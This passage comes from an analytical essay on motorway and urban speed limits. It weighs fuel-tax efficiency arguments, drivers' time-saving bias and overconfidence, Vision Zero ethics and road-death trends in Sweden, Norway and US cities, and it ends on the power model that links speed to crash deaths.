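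Tscharaktschiew's numerical model of Germany has a similar turning point. The feedback effect outweighs the external costs up to a mean speed of around 120 km/h, assuming drivers spend the time they save on something other than driving. If they use some of it to drive further on the motorway, the feedback effect outweighs them at higher speeds too. The model also assumes that drivers judge correctly how much time they save. If they overestimate it and drive too fast as a result, the tax is no longer enough, and he considers a limit "highly warranted" unless a gentler measure can correct the mistake.

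He still finds that a general limit of 130 km/h would probably not reduce economic efficiency, as long as many cars run on diesel. Germany taxes diesel at only 47.04 cents a litre, so diesel drivers pay less for each extra litre they burn. *A scientific view of transport policy*, a summary from his university, TU Dresden, explains that the argument from external costs fails for most drivers. But a limit of 130 would slow only the faster minority, whose tax may not cover the harm they do.

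This does not contradict van Benthem's results. Tscharaktschiew expects his results to hold in many European countries but probably not in North America, where fuel taxes are much lower. *Efficient Taxation of Fuel and Road Use* (2019) puts the American petrol tax below the efficient rate and the British one slightly above it. In van Benthem's data, tax added 38 cents to a gallon of petrol, or about 10 cents to a litre. Like Tscharaktschiew, he treated the tax as a transfer and left it out of the social cost.

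### Doubts about the fuel-tax argument

If fuel tax closes the gap between the speed that is best for drivers themselves and the speed that is best for society, abolishing it would make drivers speed up by the size of that gap. Specht and Wessel found that on stretches of the autobahn without a limit, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices lowers speed by only about 0.5 percent. At that rate, if petrol costs €2 a litre, including 65 cents of tax, abolishing the tax would raise a speed of 120 km/h to about 122.

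The gap can be 2 percent only if drivers already bear about nine tenths of the crash costs. If they bear 76 percent, as van Benthem's method would suggest for fatal accidents, the gap is about 6 percent and the tax closes only a third of it. Drivers might respond more strongly to a permanent tax than to prices that change from week to week. Even so, the argument depends on drivers noticing how much speed adds to their fuel costs, and this evidence suggests that many give it little thought.

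The result also depends on how many crashes speed causes, and there was little German evidence on this when Tscharaktschiew wrote. Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025) describes research by Maike Metz-Peeters, who estimates that a limit of 120 km/h would cut motorway deaths by 35 percent. The larger that effect, the more tax a fast driver would have to pay to cover the harm to others.

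A cost-benefit analysis by Gössling and colleagues (2023), reported by the climate news site Carbon Brief, found that a 130 km/h limit in Germany would bring a net gain of €951 million a year. Sieg objects that the analysis counts drivers' savings on fuel tax as a benefit, although the government would lose the same amount. Removing those savings lowers the estimated gain by €378 million.

Sieg's other main objection is that Gössling and colleagues used average speeds. In his example, 79 percent of drivers travel at about 115 km/h and are unaffected by the limit, while the rest travel at 160 km/h and value their time at €49 an hour. The average speed is the same as in the original analysis, but the lost time costs €678 million more, which eliminates the remaining gain. The drivers whom a limit slows down may be the ones with most to lose, as defenders of free choice have long argued. But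 Sieg chose these two types of driver to illustrate his point and did not measure how the value of time varies with speed. Some people drive at 160 km/h because they enjoy it.

Tscharaktschiew also rejects the €951 million estimate. *A commentary on "The economic cost of a 130 kph speed limit in Germany"*, which he co-wrote, concludes that the analysis behind it cannot settle whether a limit would be efficient. These criticisms undermine one estimate of the gain but do not show that a limit would do net harm. In *Tempolimit 130 auf Autobahnen* ("a 130 km/h limit on motorways"), Bauernschuster and Traxler reviewed German data and international research and judged that the benefits probably exceed the costs, though they warned that causal evidence is scarce. According to Haimerl's (2021) summary of their work, they count benefits to people who live near motorways.

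The fuel-tax argument works only while the tax stays high, and governments change fuel taxes for reasons unrelated to speed. In September 2026, with fuel at record prices, the German parliament approved a cut of around 17 cents a litre from October to the end of the year (Xinhua, *Germany approves fuel tax cut to reduce energy costs*, 2026). A similar cut had applied in May and June. In November, Euronews' *Germany cuts energy tax and extends fuel price cap in 2027* (2026) reported further relief for the following year. Each cut reduces what a fast driver pays towards the harm she may do, without making the roads safer.

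Electric cars are a more lasting problem for the argument. Their drivers pay no fuel tax, so *t* in the equation above is zero, however fast they go. An electric car has no exhaust, which removes much of the pollution that mattered so much in van Benthem's results, but it can kill somebody in another car just as a petrol car can. Driving fast also drains the battery, which gives the driver a private reason to slow down but doesn't charge them for the risk to others. As electric cars replace petrol ones, crashes will make up more of the external cost of speed, and fewer drivers will pay for that cost through fuel tax. A road charge based on satellite positioning, which *Efficient Taxation of Fuel and Road Use* recommends alongside a petrol tax, could cover electric cars too, but it would have to vary with speed to serve the purpose Tscharaktschiew gives the fuel tax.

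## The case for limits that protect drivers from their own mistakes

Suppose a driver is alone on an empty motorway at night and can hurt nobody but herself. Under Mill's harm principle, she may go as fast as she likes. Paternalists reply that the speed she chooses may still be bad for her by her own standards. She wants to get home quickly and safely, but she may misjudge how much time she saves by going faster or how much danger she adds.

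Overestimating the time saved by driving faster has the same effect on a driver's speed as ignoring part of the crash cost. If she believes that speeding up saves *m* times as much time as it really does, *mw* replaces *w* in the formula for the best speed. A driver who thinks the saving is twice its true size therefore chooses the same speed as one who bears only half the crash cost, 115 km/h when 100 would suit her best. If her time is worth €20 an hour, as in the earlier example, the mistake costs her about 1.1 cents per kilometre.

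### Misjudging the time saved

Over a distance *D*, speeding up from *V*₁ to *V*₂ saves

*t* = *D*(1/*V*₁ − 1/*V*₂)

On a 10 km trip, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 3 minutes (15 down to 12), while going from 80 to 130 km/h saves 2.9 (7.5 down to 4.6). The psychologist Svenson asked people to compare such pairs by intuition in *Decisions among time saving options* (2008), and most expected the jump from 80 to 130 to save more.

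Those two options are nearly tied, so the mistake is mild. *We're useless at choosing between time-saving options* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a worse mistake from the same research. Over 100 km, going from 30 to 50 km/h saves 80 minutes and going from 60 to 130 km/h saves 54, yet most people picked the increase from 60 to 130.

Svenson found that people judge the time saved by speeding up from *V*₁ to *V*₂ over a distance *D* roughly as *D*(*V*₂ − *V*₁)/*V*₂. The correct formula is *D*(*V*₂ − *V*₁)/(*V*₁*V*₂), so they in effect forget to divide by the starting speed, and the ratio of the judged saving to the true one rises with that speed. In an example from *Exploring the time-saving bias* (Peer, 2010), the judged saving is *V*₁/60 times the true one, which makes it correct at a starting speed of 60 km/h, a third too small at 40 and two thirds too large at 100. Psychologists call this pattern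 the time-saving bias, but they are less sure which rule of thumb produces it. In *Pace yourself* (Peer and Gamliel, 2013), most of the answers Americans gave about speeding up from 50 mph fitted neither Svenson's rule nor its main rival.

These findings come from questionnaires, and people might do better at the wheel. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested 12 drivers in a simulator. Each driver made two 17-minute trips, one of 8.5 km at 30 km/h and one of 28.3 km at 100 km/h. After each trip, they drove the same road again and tried to arrive exactly three minutes sooner. On average, they saved 6.1 minutes when the first trip was at 30 km/h, but only 2.2 minutes when it was at 100 km/h. They believed they had saved close to three minutes both times.

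So the bias also appears in a simulator, but it does not always make people drive too fast. To gain three minutes from 100 km/h, the drivers needed to average 121 km/h but averaged only 114. A motorway driver who weighs time saved against danger overestimates the time saved and drives too fast, whereas one with a deadline underestimates the speed needed and arrives late. In town, a deadline has the opposite effect. Peer's participants overestimated the speed they needed to arrive on time by 9 to 12 percent when they started from 40 or 50 km/h. The paternalist case for a motorway limit depends on drivers who weigh time saved against danger, and none of these experiments measured how common they are.

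### What the error costs

Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, used German motorway data to estimate that a new driver who knew about the bias would pay at most 1.2 cents per kilometre to be rid of it. That comes to roughly €500 to €1,500 over a lifetime of moderate motorway driving, mostly because of extra fuel and crash risk. A driving school that could cure the bias could justify raising its fees by at least a third, and more likely by two thirds.

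The cost is far below 1.2 cents if drivers also lose something by arriving early or late. It disappears once he counts the extra fuel tax that fast drivers pay, which the government can return to them. Drivers still run the extra risk, but the returned money compensates them for it.

Even the upper figure is only €1.20 on a 100 km trip, which is a weak reason to override anyone's choice. The bias matters more as an objection to the fuel-tax argument, because Tscharaktschiew accepts that the argument fails if drivers misjudge the time they save. But that is a reason for limits that protect other people, and someone who rejects paternalism entirely could accept it.

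A recent American study seems to show that speeders gain almost nothing. Nature Asia's *Avoiding speeding could have saved US drivers $22 million daily in 2021* (2026) reports that Bharat Jayaprakash and William Northrop analysed more than 120 million trips from four days in 2021, one in each season. Of these trips, 43 percent involved some speeding. Without it, the average person would have spent 54 seconds longer on the road each day, and drivers together would have saved $22 million a day in fuel.

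Both the 54 seconds saved a day and the fuel used to save them are small for each driver. If the average applies to some 230 million licensed drivers, speeding saved them about 3.5 million hours a day, at a little over $6 of fuel per hour saved. Anyone who values an hour at $15, as van Benthem assumed, would pay that if fuel were the only cost. Whether speeding was a mistake therefore depends on the danger, which the $22 million fuel cost doesn't include.

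### Misjudging the danger

Most drivers think they drive better than most others. In a well-known experiment (Svenson, 1981), 88 percent of the American participants and 77 percent of the Swedish ones rated themselves safer than the median of their group. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues repeated it online with 1,203 Americans in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (2023), asking them to compare themselves with other drivers in their state. More than 90 percent rated themselves safer than the median, and half put themselves among the safest 30 percent.

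Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, show that drivers who rate themselves above average could all be reasoning correctly, even when they are a majority. In their example, a third of drivers have an 80 percent chance of causing an accident in a given period, a third have a 40 percent chance and a third have none. No driver knows at first which group he is in. After one period, 60 percent of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each of these drivers has a 5/9 chance of belonging to the best third, a 1/3 chance of belonging to the middle third and a 1/9 chance of belonging to the worst. They should therefore all rate themselves above average.

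Benoît and Dubra (2011) conclude in *Apparent Overconfidence* that such rankings alone cannot show overconfidence, but they do not claim that drivers judge themselves correctly. Later experiments designed to meet their objection found some overconfidence, but did not test drivers on the road.

A better test compares what people believe about their risk with the actual death rate. Andersson (2011), in *Perception of Own Death Risk*, analysed a postal survey of 920 Swedes, who were told that the average yearly risk of dying in a car crash was 7 in 100,000 and then estimated their own. Men of every age group underestimated their risk, while women of every group except the youngest overestimated theirs. The two sexes gave similar answers, although the men's actual risk was more than three times the women's (9.9 against 3.0 per 100,000). The wording may explain some of this, since men who answered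 close to 7 would underestimate their risk and women who did so would overestimate theirs. Taken at face value, the survey supports protecting men from their own optimism. It also suggests that many women may already drive more slowly than they would if they knew their actual risk.

None of these surveys tested whether drivers know how much danger each extra km/h adds, which they need to know when choosing a speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so it nearly doubles between 50 and 70 km/h. *Different heuristics and same bias* (Svenson, Gonzalez and Eriksson, 2018) lists overestimating how well one can brake after speeding up as a typical driver error. Peer cites research in which the time-saving bias went together with underestimating how braking distance and crash risk grow with speed, which would suggest that the same people overestimate the benefit of speed and underestimate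 its danger.

Experience does little to correct drivers' mistakes about risk. At the Swedish average, someone who drives for fifty years has about a 1-in-290 chance of dying in a crash, so nearly everyone who speeds gets home safely and concludes that speeding is safe. Erev reviews experiments in which people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read a description of the odds, but most behave as if "it won't happen to me" once they get feedback on their own choices. *Speeding and Rare Events* (2021) applies this finding to speeding, which is plausible, although the experiments were about other choices. The finding also suggests that a frightening statistic in a road-safety campaign may work on the day a driver reads it but lose its effect over a hundred uneventful trips.

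### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism corrects a mistake so that people can do what they would want if they understood the facts, while hard paternalism overrides a preference formed with knowledge of the facts. Mill accepted a version of soft paternalism in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill writes, an official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might not collapse, so that crossing it is only a risk, as speeding is, Mill thinks the official should warn the man and let him decide.

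A display of minutes saved is the mildest measure, because it changes only what the driver knows. Peer and Gamliel designed a speedometer that also shows how many minutes 10 miles would take at each speed. In three online experiments with 271 people, those who saw it made fewer mistakes. When people were asked how much time a driver would save by speeding up from 50 mph, the share of correct answers rose from 14 to only 28 percent. For speeding up from 100 km/h, it rose from 54 to 74 percent. Nobody was driving, so these results do not show whether the display would slow anyone down. In town it might even lead some people to drive faster, because they would learn that a little extra speed saves more time than they thought.

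A warning on a roadside sign or from the car itself also leaves the choice with the driver. But it is closer to pressure than the display is, especially if it exaggerates the danger to get a reaction.

A speed limit with a real penalty removes the choice for all drivers, since a legislature cannot apply it only to those who misjudge the benefit of speeding. The limit is a blunt form of soft paternalism when it applies to a driver who thinks she is saving ten minutes but is saving four, and hard paternalism when it applies to one who knows the figures and still wants to go faster.

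### Regulators, experience and drivers who make no error

Officials may share the bias. Svenson's participants also compared two plans for improving a road, one raising its average speed from 30 to 40 km/h and the other from 70 to 110. They preferred the second, although it saves about 3 minutes over 10 km and the first saves 5. A government that reasons this way will spend money on motorways when it could save more time on slow roads, and will raise limits where there is little to gain. A paternalist can reply that officials have time to do the calculation and look up crash records, and that other people can check the result. Those checks can correct the arithmetic, but officials still don't know the value of a driver's time, and their mistakes affect everyone on the road.

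Practice seems to reduce the bias but not remove it, so drivers may not overcome it without help from the state. In *Professionally biased*, Peer and Solomon (2012) interviewed 30 Jerusalem taxi drivers during a trip and gave 30 students who drove regularly a questionnaire about the same route. The taxi drivers estimated that going faster would save 2.4 times as much time as it really would, and the students 5.1 times as much. But the students were imagining the trip while the taxi drivers were making it, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

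The factor of 2.4 also depends on the starting speed. Peer and Solomon calculated the true saving from the speed each driver thought he was averaging, typically 69 km/h. According to the taxi receipts, the actual average was about 30 km/h. At that speed, driving 10 km/h faster would have saved more than three minutes, while the taxi drivers had guessed one and a half. They may have been thinking of their speedometer reading between traffic lights, in which case much of the apparent error comes from how they understood "average speed".

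A uniform limit also binds drivers who make no error, and this objection is harder to answer. The mistaken driver does 115 km/h when 100 would suit her best. A second driver, whose time really is worth €40 an hour, also chooses 115, and for him it is the right speed. A limit of 100 km/h leaves the first driver 1.1 cents per kilometre better off and the second 1.5 cents worse off. Leaving other people's safety aside, the limit does more good than harm only if at least 57 percent of the drivers it slows down are mistaken. A paternalist can reply that a higher limit would spare most of the hurried drivers and still stop the worst errors, but setting it well requires knowing how many drivers of each kind there are.

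### Telling a mistaken driver from a hurried one

We cannot settle this from speed records, because *m* and *w* appear in the formula only as a product. A driver who thinks she saves twice as much time as she really does will choose the same speed as one who judges the saving correctly but values her time twice as highly. Economists who infer the value of time from driving speeds would put the mistaken driver's at €40 an hour, twice its true value.

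One way to tell hurried drivers from mistaken ones is to look at a choice where they are told how much time they would save. If a toll road posts both its price and the time it saves, hurried drivers should be willing to pay €40 for each hour saved, and mistaken drivers only €20. Another way is to put a display of minutes saved in the cars of a randomly chosen group and record their speeds for some months. On motorways, mistaken drivers should slow down, while hurried drivers should keep to their usual speed.

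The closest thing to this so far is an on-road experiment, *A study on young male drivers’ performance and cognitive shifts*, in which young men drove routes around a campus with a reward for saving time. They sped and changed lanes more often, which shortened the trip where there were no traffic lights but made little difference where there were. Most of the drivers accepted these results when the researchers showed them, but agreeing with a finding in a survey is easier than slowing down on the way to work.

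The display experiment would not settle every case. A driver who keeps her speed when shown the minutes may value her time highly or enjoy driving fast, and stopping her for her own good would then be hard paternalism. She may also be wrong about the danger, and the experiment would not show whether she is.

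## The case for accepting no road deaths

Vision Zero starts from what a crash does to the human body, whereas the positions described so far start from the speed a driver would choose and the question of whether anyone should change it. The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero by a large majority in October 1997, with the long-term aim that nobody should die or suffer a lasting serious injury on the roads.

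*The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from the transport ministry's memorandum on the policy, argues that because people will always make mistakes in traffic and the body can absorb only so much force, those who design roads and vehicles should make sure that an ordinary mistake never exposes anyone to more force than the body can absorb. Swedish law had placed almost all the responsibility on road users, who were supposed to take enough care to avoid accidents. Under Vision Zero, road users must still obey the rules, but if they fail to and somebody is badly hurt, the designers have to take further steps.

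Under Vision Zero, crashes are acceptable as long as nobody is seriously hurt. A roundabout can have more crashes than the traffic lights it replaced and still be safer, because the cars that collide there are moving slowly. Engineers who follow Vision Zero therefore set a road's speed limit by considering what drivers could hit, instead of measuring how fast they already drive, as the 85th percentile rule requires.

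### Survivable speeds

Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, turned this principle into long-term maximum speeds. Claes Tingvall was one of the memorandum's authors.

| What can happen on the road | Highest travel speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 |
| A car hits another car from the side | 50 |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 |
| A car can hit only the roadside or a barrier | 100 or more |

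The limit for side impacts is lower because a car door has far less room to crumple than a bonnet. All four figures are for cars of the best current design in which everyone wears a seat belt, so Tingvall and Haworth also wanted devices that stop drunk or unbelted people from driving.

These speeds depend on the road, so engineers can raise them. If they put a barrier between the two directions of traffic and remove the crossings, a 70 km/h road can become a 100 km/h road. Otherwise, the speed has to come down to what the road allows.

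The pedestrian figure of 30 km/h affects the most streets, and it is close to the 20 mph that Wales has made its default in built-up areas. Suppose a child steps out 18 metres ahead of a car. A driver doing 30 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry street stops just in time. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 21 metres before the driver brakes, so it hits the child at 50 km/h.

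Estimates of how many pedestrians survive being hit by a vehicle have changed. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of Toronto, repeats the figures that campaigners long used: 90 percent survive at 30 km/h, half at 40 to 45 km/h and fewer than 20 percent at 50 km/h. But it also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that puts the risk of death at 30 km/h at 5 percent, down from 10 percent in the older figures.

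The older estimate that 80 percent of pedestrians hit at 50 km/h die also looks much too high. In *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues (2010) studied 37 pedestrians hit by cars in Berlin at an average of 49.5 km/h, and 24 percent of them died. The sample is small and the speeds ranged from 28 to 93 km/h, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. The older estimates probably relied on records that included nearly all the deaths but missed many of the people who were not badly hurt.

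About one in twenty pedestrians hit at 30 km/h dies, and the risk rises with speed, with no sharp threshold at 30. Choosing a limit of 30 instead of 20 or 40 is therefore a decision about how much risk to tolerate, although it is easy to mistake for a measurement. One argument for 30 is that many drivers brake before they hit anyone, so the impact is often slower than the travel speed. Vision Zero also aims to prevent lasting injuries, which occur at lower speeds than most deaths.

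### Why lives may not be traded for minutes

An economist could accept all these figures and still support a 50 km/h limit in a town, since each kilometre takes 48 seconds longer at 30 km/h. Supporters of Vision Zero refuse to weigh travel time against deaths and serious injuries. The memorandum states that "it can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" while using the roads. One proposed rule for designers is that "life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society".

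Part of the argument is that roads should be held to the same standard as workplaces and other forms of transport. *This is Vision Zero*, from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), points out that nobody regards deaths as a normal part of running a factory, a railway or an airline. In Sweden in the early 1990s, 5.8 car drivers died per billion kilometres travelled, about eighty times the rate of 0.07 people on the state railway. Belin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to design and partly to the professionals who operate trains and aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because railways can choose their drivers, unlike road authorities.

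The case also depends on who decides to trade safety for speed. An engineer who sets a 90 km/h limit on an undivided road puts other people's lives at risk, whereas a driver who speeds on an empty road risks her own. *Vision zero*, a later history of the policy of the same name, argues that a professional provider has no right to exchange citizens' lives and health for benefits to society. A higher limit saves thousands of drivers a few minutes, but the few people killed may have gained nothing from it.

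Supporters of this view object to cost-benefit analysis, whatever its results, because it can accept preventable deaths. If a barrier costs more than the value placed on the deaths it would prevent, those deaths become part of the best available outcome, and nobody has to do anything more about them. Under Vision Zero, every death obliges the designers to prevent another like it. Belin and colleagues describe this as moving from "what can we do?" to "what must we do?"

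In the formula for the social optimum, a higher value of travel time justifies a higher speed. Under Vision Zero, the road sets the maximum speed, so a higher value of time can instead justify building a safer road. Raising the speed from 70 to 100 km/h saves about 15 seconds per kilometre, worth 8.6 cents to a driver whose time is worth €20 an hour. On a road with 10,000 cars a day, the saving is about €313,000 a year for each kilometre, which could help pay for the barrier. Tingvall and Haworth say a society can increase mobility only by making its roads safer.

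Some critics deny that road deaths are always unacceptable. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, compares driving with skiing and swimming, which also kill people every year but which most societies leave alone because the participants chose the risk. The comparison fits a lone motorcyclist better than a pedestrian. According to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), Sweden's official road casualty statistics, 27 of the 203 people who died in 2025 were on foot and 25 were on bicycles. Nine were children, none of them in a car, lorry or bus. Unlike skiing, using the roads is also a necessity for most people.

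### The cost of preventing the last deaths

Economists reply that a government with a limited budget has to choose which lives to save, whether it admits it or not. Suppose it has €10 million and can spend it either on a barrier that will save one life or on pedestrian crossings that will save five. If it builds the barrier, four more people die than if it builds the crossings. Refusing to put a price on life does not prevent those four deaths, and may make them harder to notice.

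The Swedish government never quite gave up such prices. The same memorandum reports that Swedes would pay almost SEK 12 million to prevent one statistical death, which is effectively a VSL. Medical and other costs bring the figure to SEK 12.9 million, which the memorandum says planners can use to evaluate investments. The overall goal of Swedish transport policy is still economic efficiency together with long-term sustainability (Trafikanalys, 2026).

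Elvik took the economists' objection furthest in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* He designed a hypothetical programme for Norway that would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to 90. Poorer people die younger on average, so a programme that makes a country poorer may cause deaths in other ways. Elvik reviewed estimates of how much lost income leads to one additional death, which ranged from NOK 25 million to NOK 317 million. Using the lowest estimate, he calculated that the programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year but cause about 1,355 other deaths.

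The result depends almost entirely on that choice. Elvik's figures imply an income loss of about NOK 34 billion a year. At the top of his range, that loss would cause about 107 deaths, and the programme would save roughly 100 lives a year on balance. He accepts that no study has fully established that lower income causes the extra deaths, though he thinks it probably does. His calculation shows that a Vision Zero programme could cause more deaths than it prevents, and he doesn't claim that it would.

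He also argues that if the aim is to minimize deaths, the state should hold a lottery and kill the losers so that their organs can save several other people. This objection is a problem for someone who wants the fewest deaths from all causes. Supporters of Vision Zero can answer that their rule forbids exchanging one person's life for a benefit to others, which would rule out the lottery. But that answer makes it harder for them to explain how they would choose between the barrier and the crossings.

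In practice, the two sides might agree about most road deaths. In a separate report on Norwegian safety strategies, Elvik (1999) estimated that using every measure whose benefits exceeded its costs would prevent about 180 deaths a year, without Norway spending more on road safety than it already did. That is close to the 210 in his Vision Zero programme, although the two analyses may not be strictly comparable. If both estimates are roughly right, Norway's main failing at the time was following neither approach.

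### Zero as a direction

Most defenders answer the charge of extravagance by denying that zero is a literal target. Tingvall and Haworth write that it does not have to be reached by any particular date, and see it as a description of the best road system, which planners can use to choose what to build next. The memorandum likewise describes it as neither possible nor especially useful to say when Sweden would reach zero or at what cost. Putting safety before everything else immediately would require the government to close the roads, which no supporter has proposed.

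On this reading, the government still makes compromises but treats them as temporary. Similarly, police forces have limited budgets and cannot prevent every killing, but no police chief announces an optimal number of manslaughters. Critics also say that an impossible goal discourages the people who have to pursue it. Defenders reply that people can work towards complete equality or justice without expecting to achieve it.

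Elvebakk doubts that the difference amounts to much, since someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who wants none will both do their best. This seems right about any single year's budget. Tingvall himself wrote in 1997 that a life-saving measure must be taken unless a more cost-effective one would bring the same safety benefit, which uses part of the economist's method. The difference shows up later, when a barrier costs too much for the lives it would save. An analyst using cost-benefit methods can reject it and stop there, while a Vision Zero planner has to lower the speed limit or keep looking for a cheaper barrier.

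This reading makes the policy easier to defend but less informative. A planner can use it to identify unsafe roads, but not to decide how much a country should spend on them this year or how long drivers should put up with lower limits in the meantime. To make those decisions, a government has to compare safety with its other aims, for example with cost-benefit estimates of the best speed limit, which Vision Zero's supporters reject.

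### Deaths in Sweden and Norway

Road deaths in Sweden fell from 904 in 1989 to a preliminary 525 in 1996, the year before parliament adopted Vision Zero. Belin and colleagues attributed most of the fall to an end in traffic growth. Petrol had become more expensive and there were fewer young drivers. The researchers warned that deaths might rise again when the economy recovered.

Parliament then set an interim target of halving deaths between 1996 and 2007, according to *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*, a report by its transport committee (Trafikutskottet). That meant no more than 270 deaths. There were still 519 in 2003, and a Trafikverket progress report called the pace unsatisfactory. Sweden missed the target, since 319 people still died in 2011.

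The longer record is better. The 203 deaths in 2025 were the fewest since the Second World War, and the death rate has fallen by 71 percent since 2000, to 1.9 per 100,000 people. Some of the fall in the raw count comes from a change in definition, because the statistics have systematically excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* reports 21 such deaths in 2024.

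Whether deaths fell faster under Vision Zero than before it depends on the starting year chosen for the earlier period. Deaths fell by an average of 3.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2025. They fell by 7.5 percent a year from 1989 to 1996, but deaths were unusually high in 1989. From 1982 to 1996, they fell by an average of only 2.6 percent a year.

Other countries' roads also became safer. *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, a Japanese study, cites an international group's figures for 34 countries, where road deaths fell by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1998 to 2008 and 2.3 percent a year over the next decade. Gullström (2026), in *WHO*, reports World Health Organization figures showing that from 2011 to 2025 the death rate fell by 43 percent in Sweden, 36 percent in the WHO's European region and 21 percent worldwide. Sweden did better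 than Europe as a whole, but several other European countries have also adopted Vision Zero, so even this comparison does not isolate the policy's effect.

Trafikverket credits safer cars, barriers between lanes and speed cameras, and believes safer cars are more effective on more forgiving roads with suitable speed limits. The pattern of deaths is consistent with this. Most road deaths in 2025 happened outside built-up areas, most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h, which is around or above the speed at which Tingvall and Haworth thought a head-on crash survivable. Few people died on the fastest roads. However, these figures don't account for how much traffic each kind of road carries.

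Sweden's current target is at most 133 road deaths in 2030. To reach it, deaths would have to fall by about 8 percent a year, but since 2011 they have fallen by little more than 3 percent a year. Trafikverket plans to lower speeds on up to 1,200 km of roads in towns by 2030.

Norway also bases its road safety policy on Vision Zero, and its recent figures are worse. Deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to the preliminary count in MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). The road authority's figures show 95 deaths by 1 October 2026, the most at that point of the year in a decade (Sundby, *Ulykker på veiene*, 2026). Statistics Norway's total for January to October is 98 (Rizvi, *Flere dør i trafikken*, 2026).

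Norway's 87 road deaths in 2024 were slightly below the level Elvik had expected from his whole programme. This does not refute his warning about cost, because Norway took 25 years to reach that level and had better cars than he could have assumed. Deaths rose to 111 the next year under the same policy, reversing about a ninth of the fall from 300.

### Cities that adopted the policy

New York City launched its version of Vision Zero in 2014 and lowered its default speed limit that November. *Vision Zero Reimagined*, a plan the city published in September 2026, says that street redesigns, cameras, stronger laws and public engagement have saved hundreds of lives. In it, the city promises to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries within ten years.

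The longer series in SparkyData's *New York's roads are safe only by American standards* (2026) is less flattering. New York's death rate averaged 5.7 per 100,000 residents in 1995–1997 and had already fallen to 3.3 by 2011–2013. It reached a low of 2.2 in 2018, then rose to an average of 2.8 in 2022–2024. About seven tenths of the fall to the lowest three years came before the policy began. The rate fell faster afterwards, by 5.7 percent a year compared with 3.3 percent before, but SparkyData judges the difference to be at the edge of what chance could produce.

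City officials say deaths are down 30 percent under Vision Zero, while the city's own plan gives 16 percent. Both figures are correct, but they compare different years. The police recorded at least 193 deaths from January to October 2026, against 203 in the same months of 2025. *Blood on the streets* (Kim, 2026), however, reports that at least 18 cyclists had died by late August, up from 10 a year earlier.

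Rudick (2026) reports in *SFMTA Report Shows Higher Number of Severe Crashes Now* that San Francisco, which also adopted the policy in 2014, now has more severe crashes than it did then. He blames the city for talking about Vision Zero without rebuilding its streets. He may be right, but if a city's failures are taken as evidence that it never really tried, no city's record can count against the policy.

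In smaller places, chance can outweigh every other influence on the yearly number of road deaths. Halifax in Canada had 11 road deaths in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax treats these figures as evidence of a failing system in *Twenty deaths on our streets in 2025 is not 'favourable' progress* (2026). But even if the roads were equally dangerous in both years, a change at least this large, up or down, would occur about one time in seven.

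National trends can also make a city's results misleading. American road deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to about 36,640 in 2025, according to the federal estimate in CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*. If a city adopted Vision Zero at the start of 2025 and its deaths fell 7 percent, it could have claimed the fall as its own achievement even though it had only matched the national trend.

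To learn whether the policy itself saves lives, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. *A prospective statistical model to monitor the impact of the «Vision Zero»* (Fridstrøm and Tegner, 1999) proposed a way to do this soon after Sweden adopted the policy. Swedish municipalities would rebuild roads and lower speed limits at different times, so researchers could compare those that had acted with those that had not yet acted, much as van Benthem compared American highways. They would have to be careful with towns that acted because of an unusually bad year, since deaths there would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

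## How deadly speed is, and what happened when limits changed

The calculations of the private and social optimum assumed that crash costs rise with the fourth power of speed. Researchers have found roughly this relationship for deaths, though their estimates vary.

Physics explains why deaths should rise faster than speed. *The mathematical relation between collision risk and speed* (2019), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), gives two reasons. A faster car needs more distance to stop, and it hits harder if it doesn't stop in time. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 100 km/h has 11 percent more energy than one at 95. The number of deaths also depends on how often drivers get into trouble and how well their cars protect them, so it can't be predicted from physics alone.

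### The power model

The researcher Göran Nilsson studied how accidents changed when Sweden altered many of its rural speed limits between 1967 and 1972. His results became the power model, the subject of his 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*. In this model, when the mean speed on a road changes from *V*₀ to *V*₁, the number of accidents that injure anyone is multiplied by (*V*₁/*V*₀)², the number that kill or seriously injure someone by (*V*₁/*V*₀)³, and the number of fatal accidents by (*V*₁/*V*₀)⁴.

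Deaths rise a little faster than fatal accidents, because a more violent crash can kill several people. If a road had *Y*₀ fatal accidents and *Z*₀ deaths before the change, the number of deaths afterwards is

(*V*₁/*V*₀)⁴*Y*₀ + (*V*₁/*V*₀)⁸(*Z*₀ − *Y*₀)

The first term counts one death for each fatal accident, and the second counts any additional deaths. If mean speed falls by 5 percent on a road with 100 fatal accidents and 110 deaths a year, fatal accidents drop to 81 and deaths fall by a fifth, to 88.

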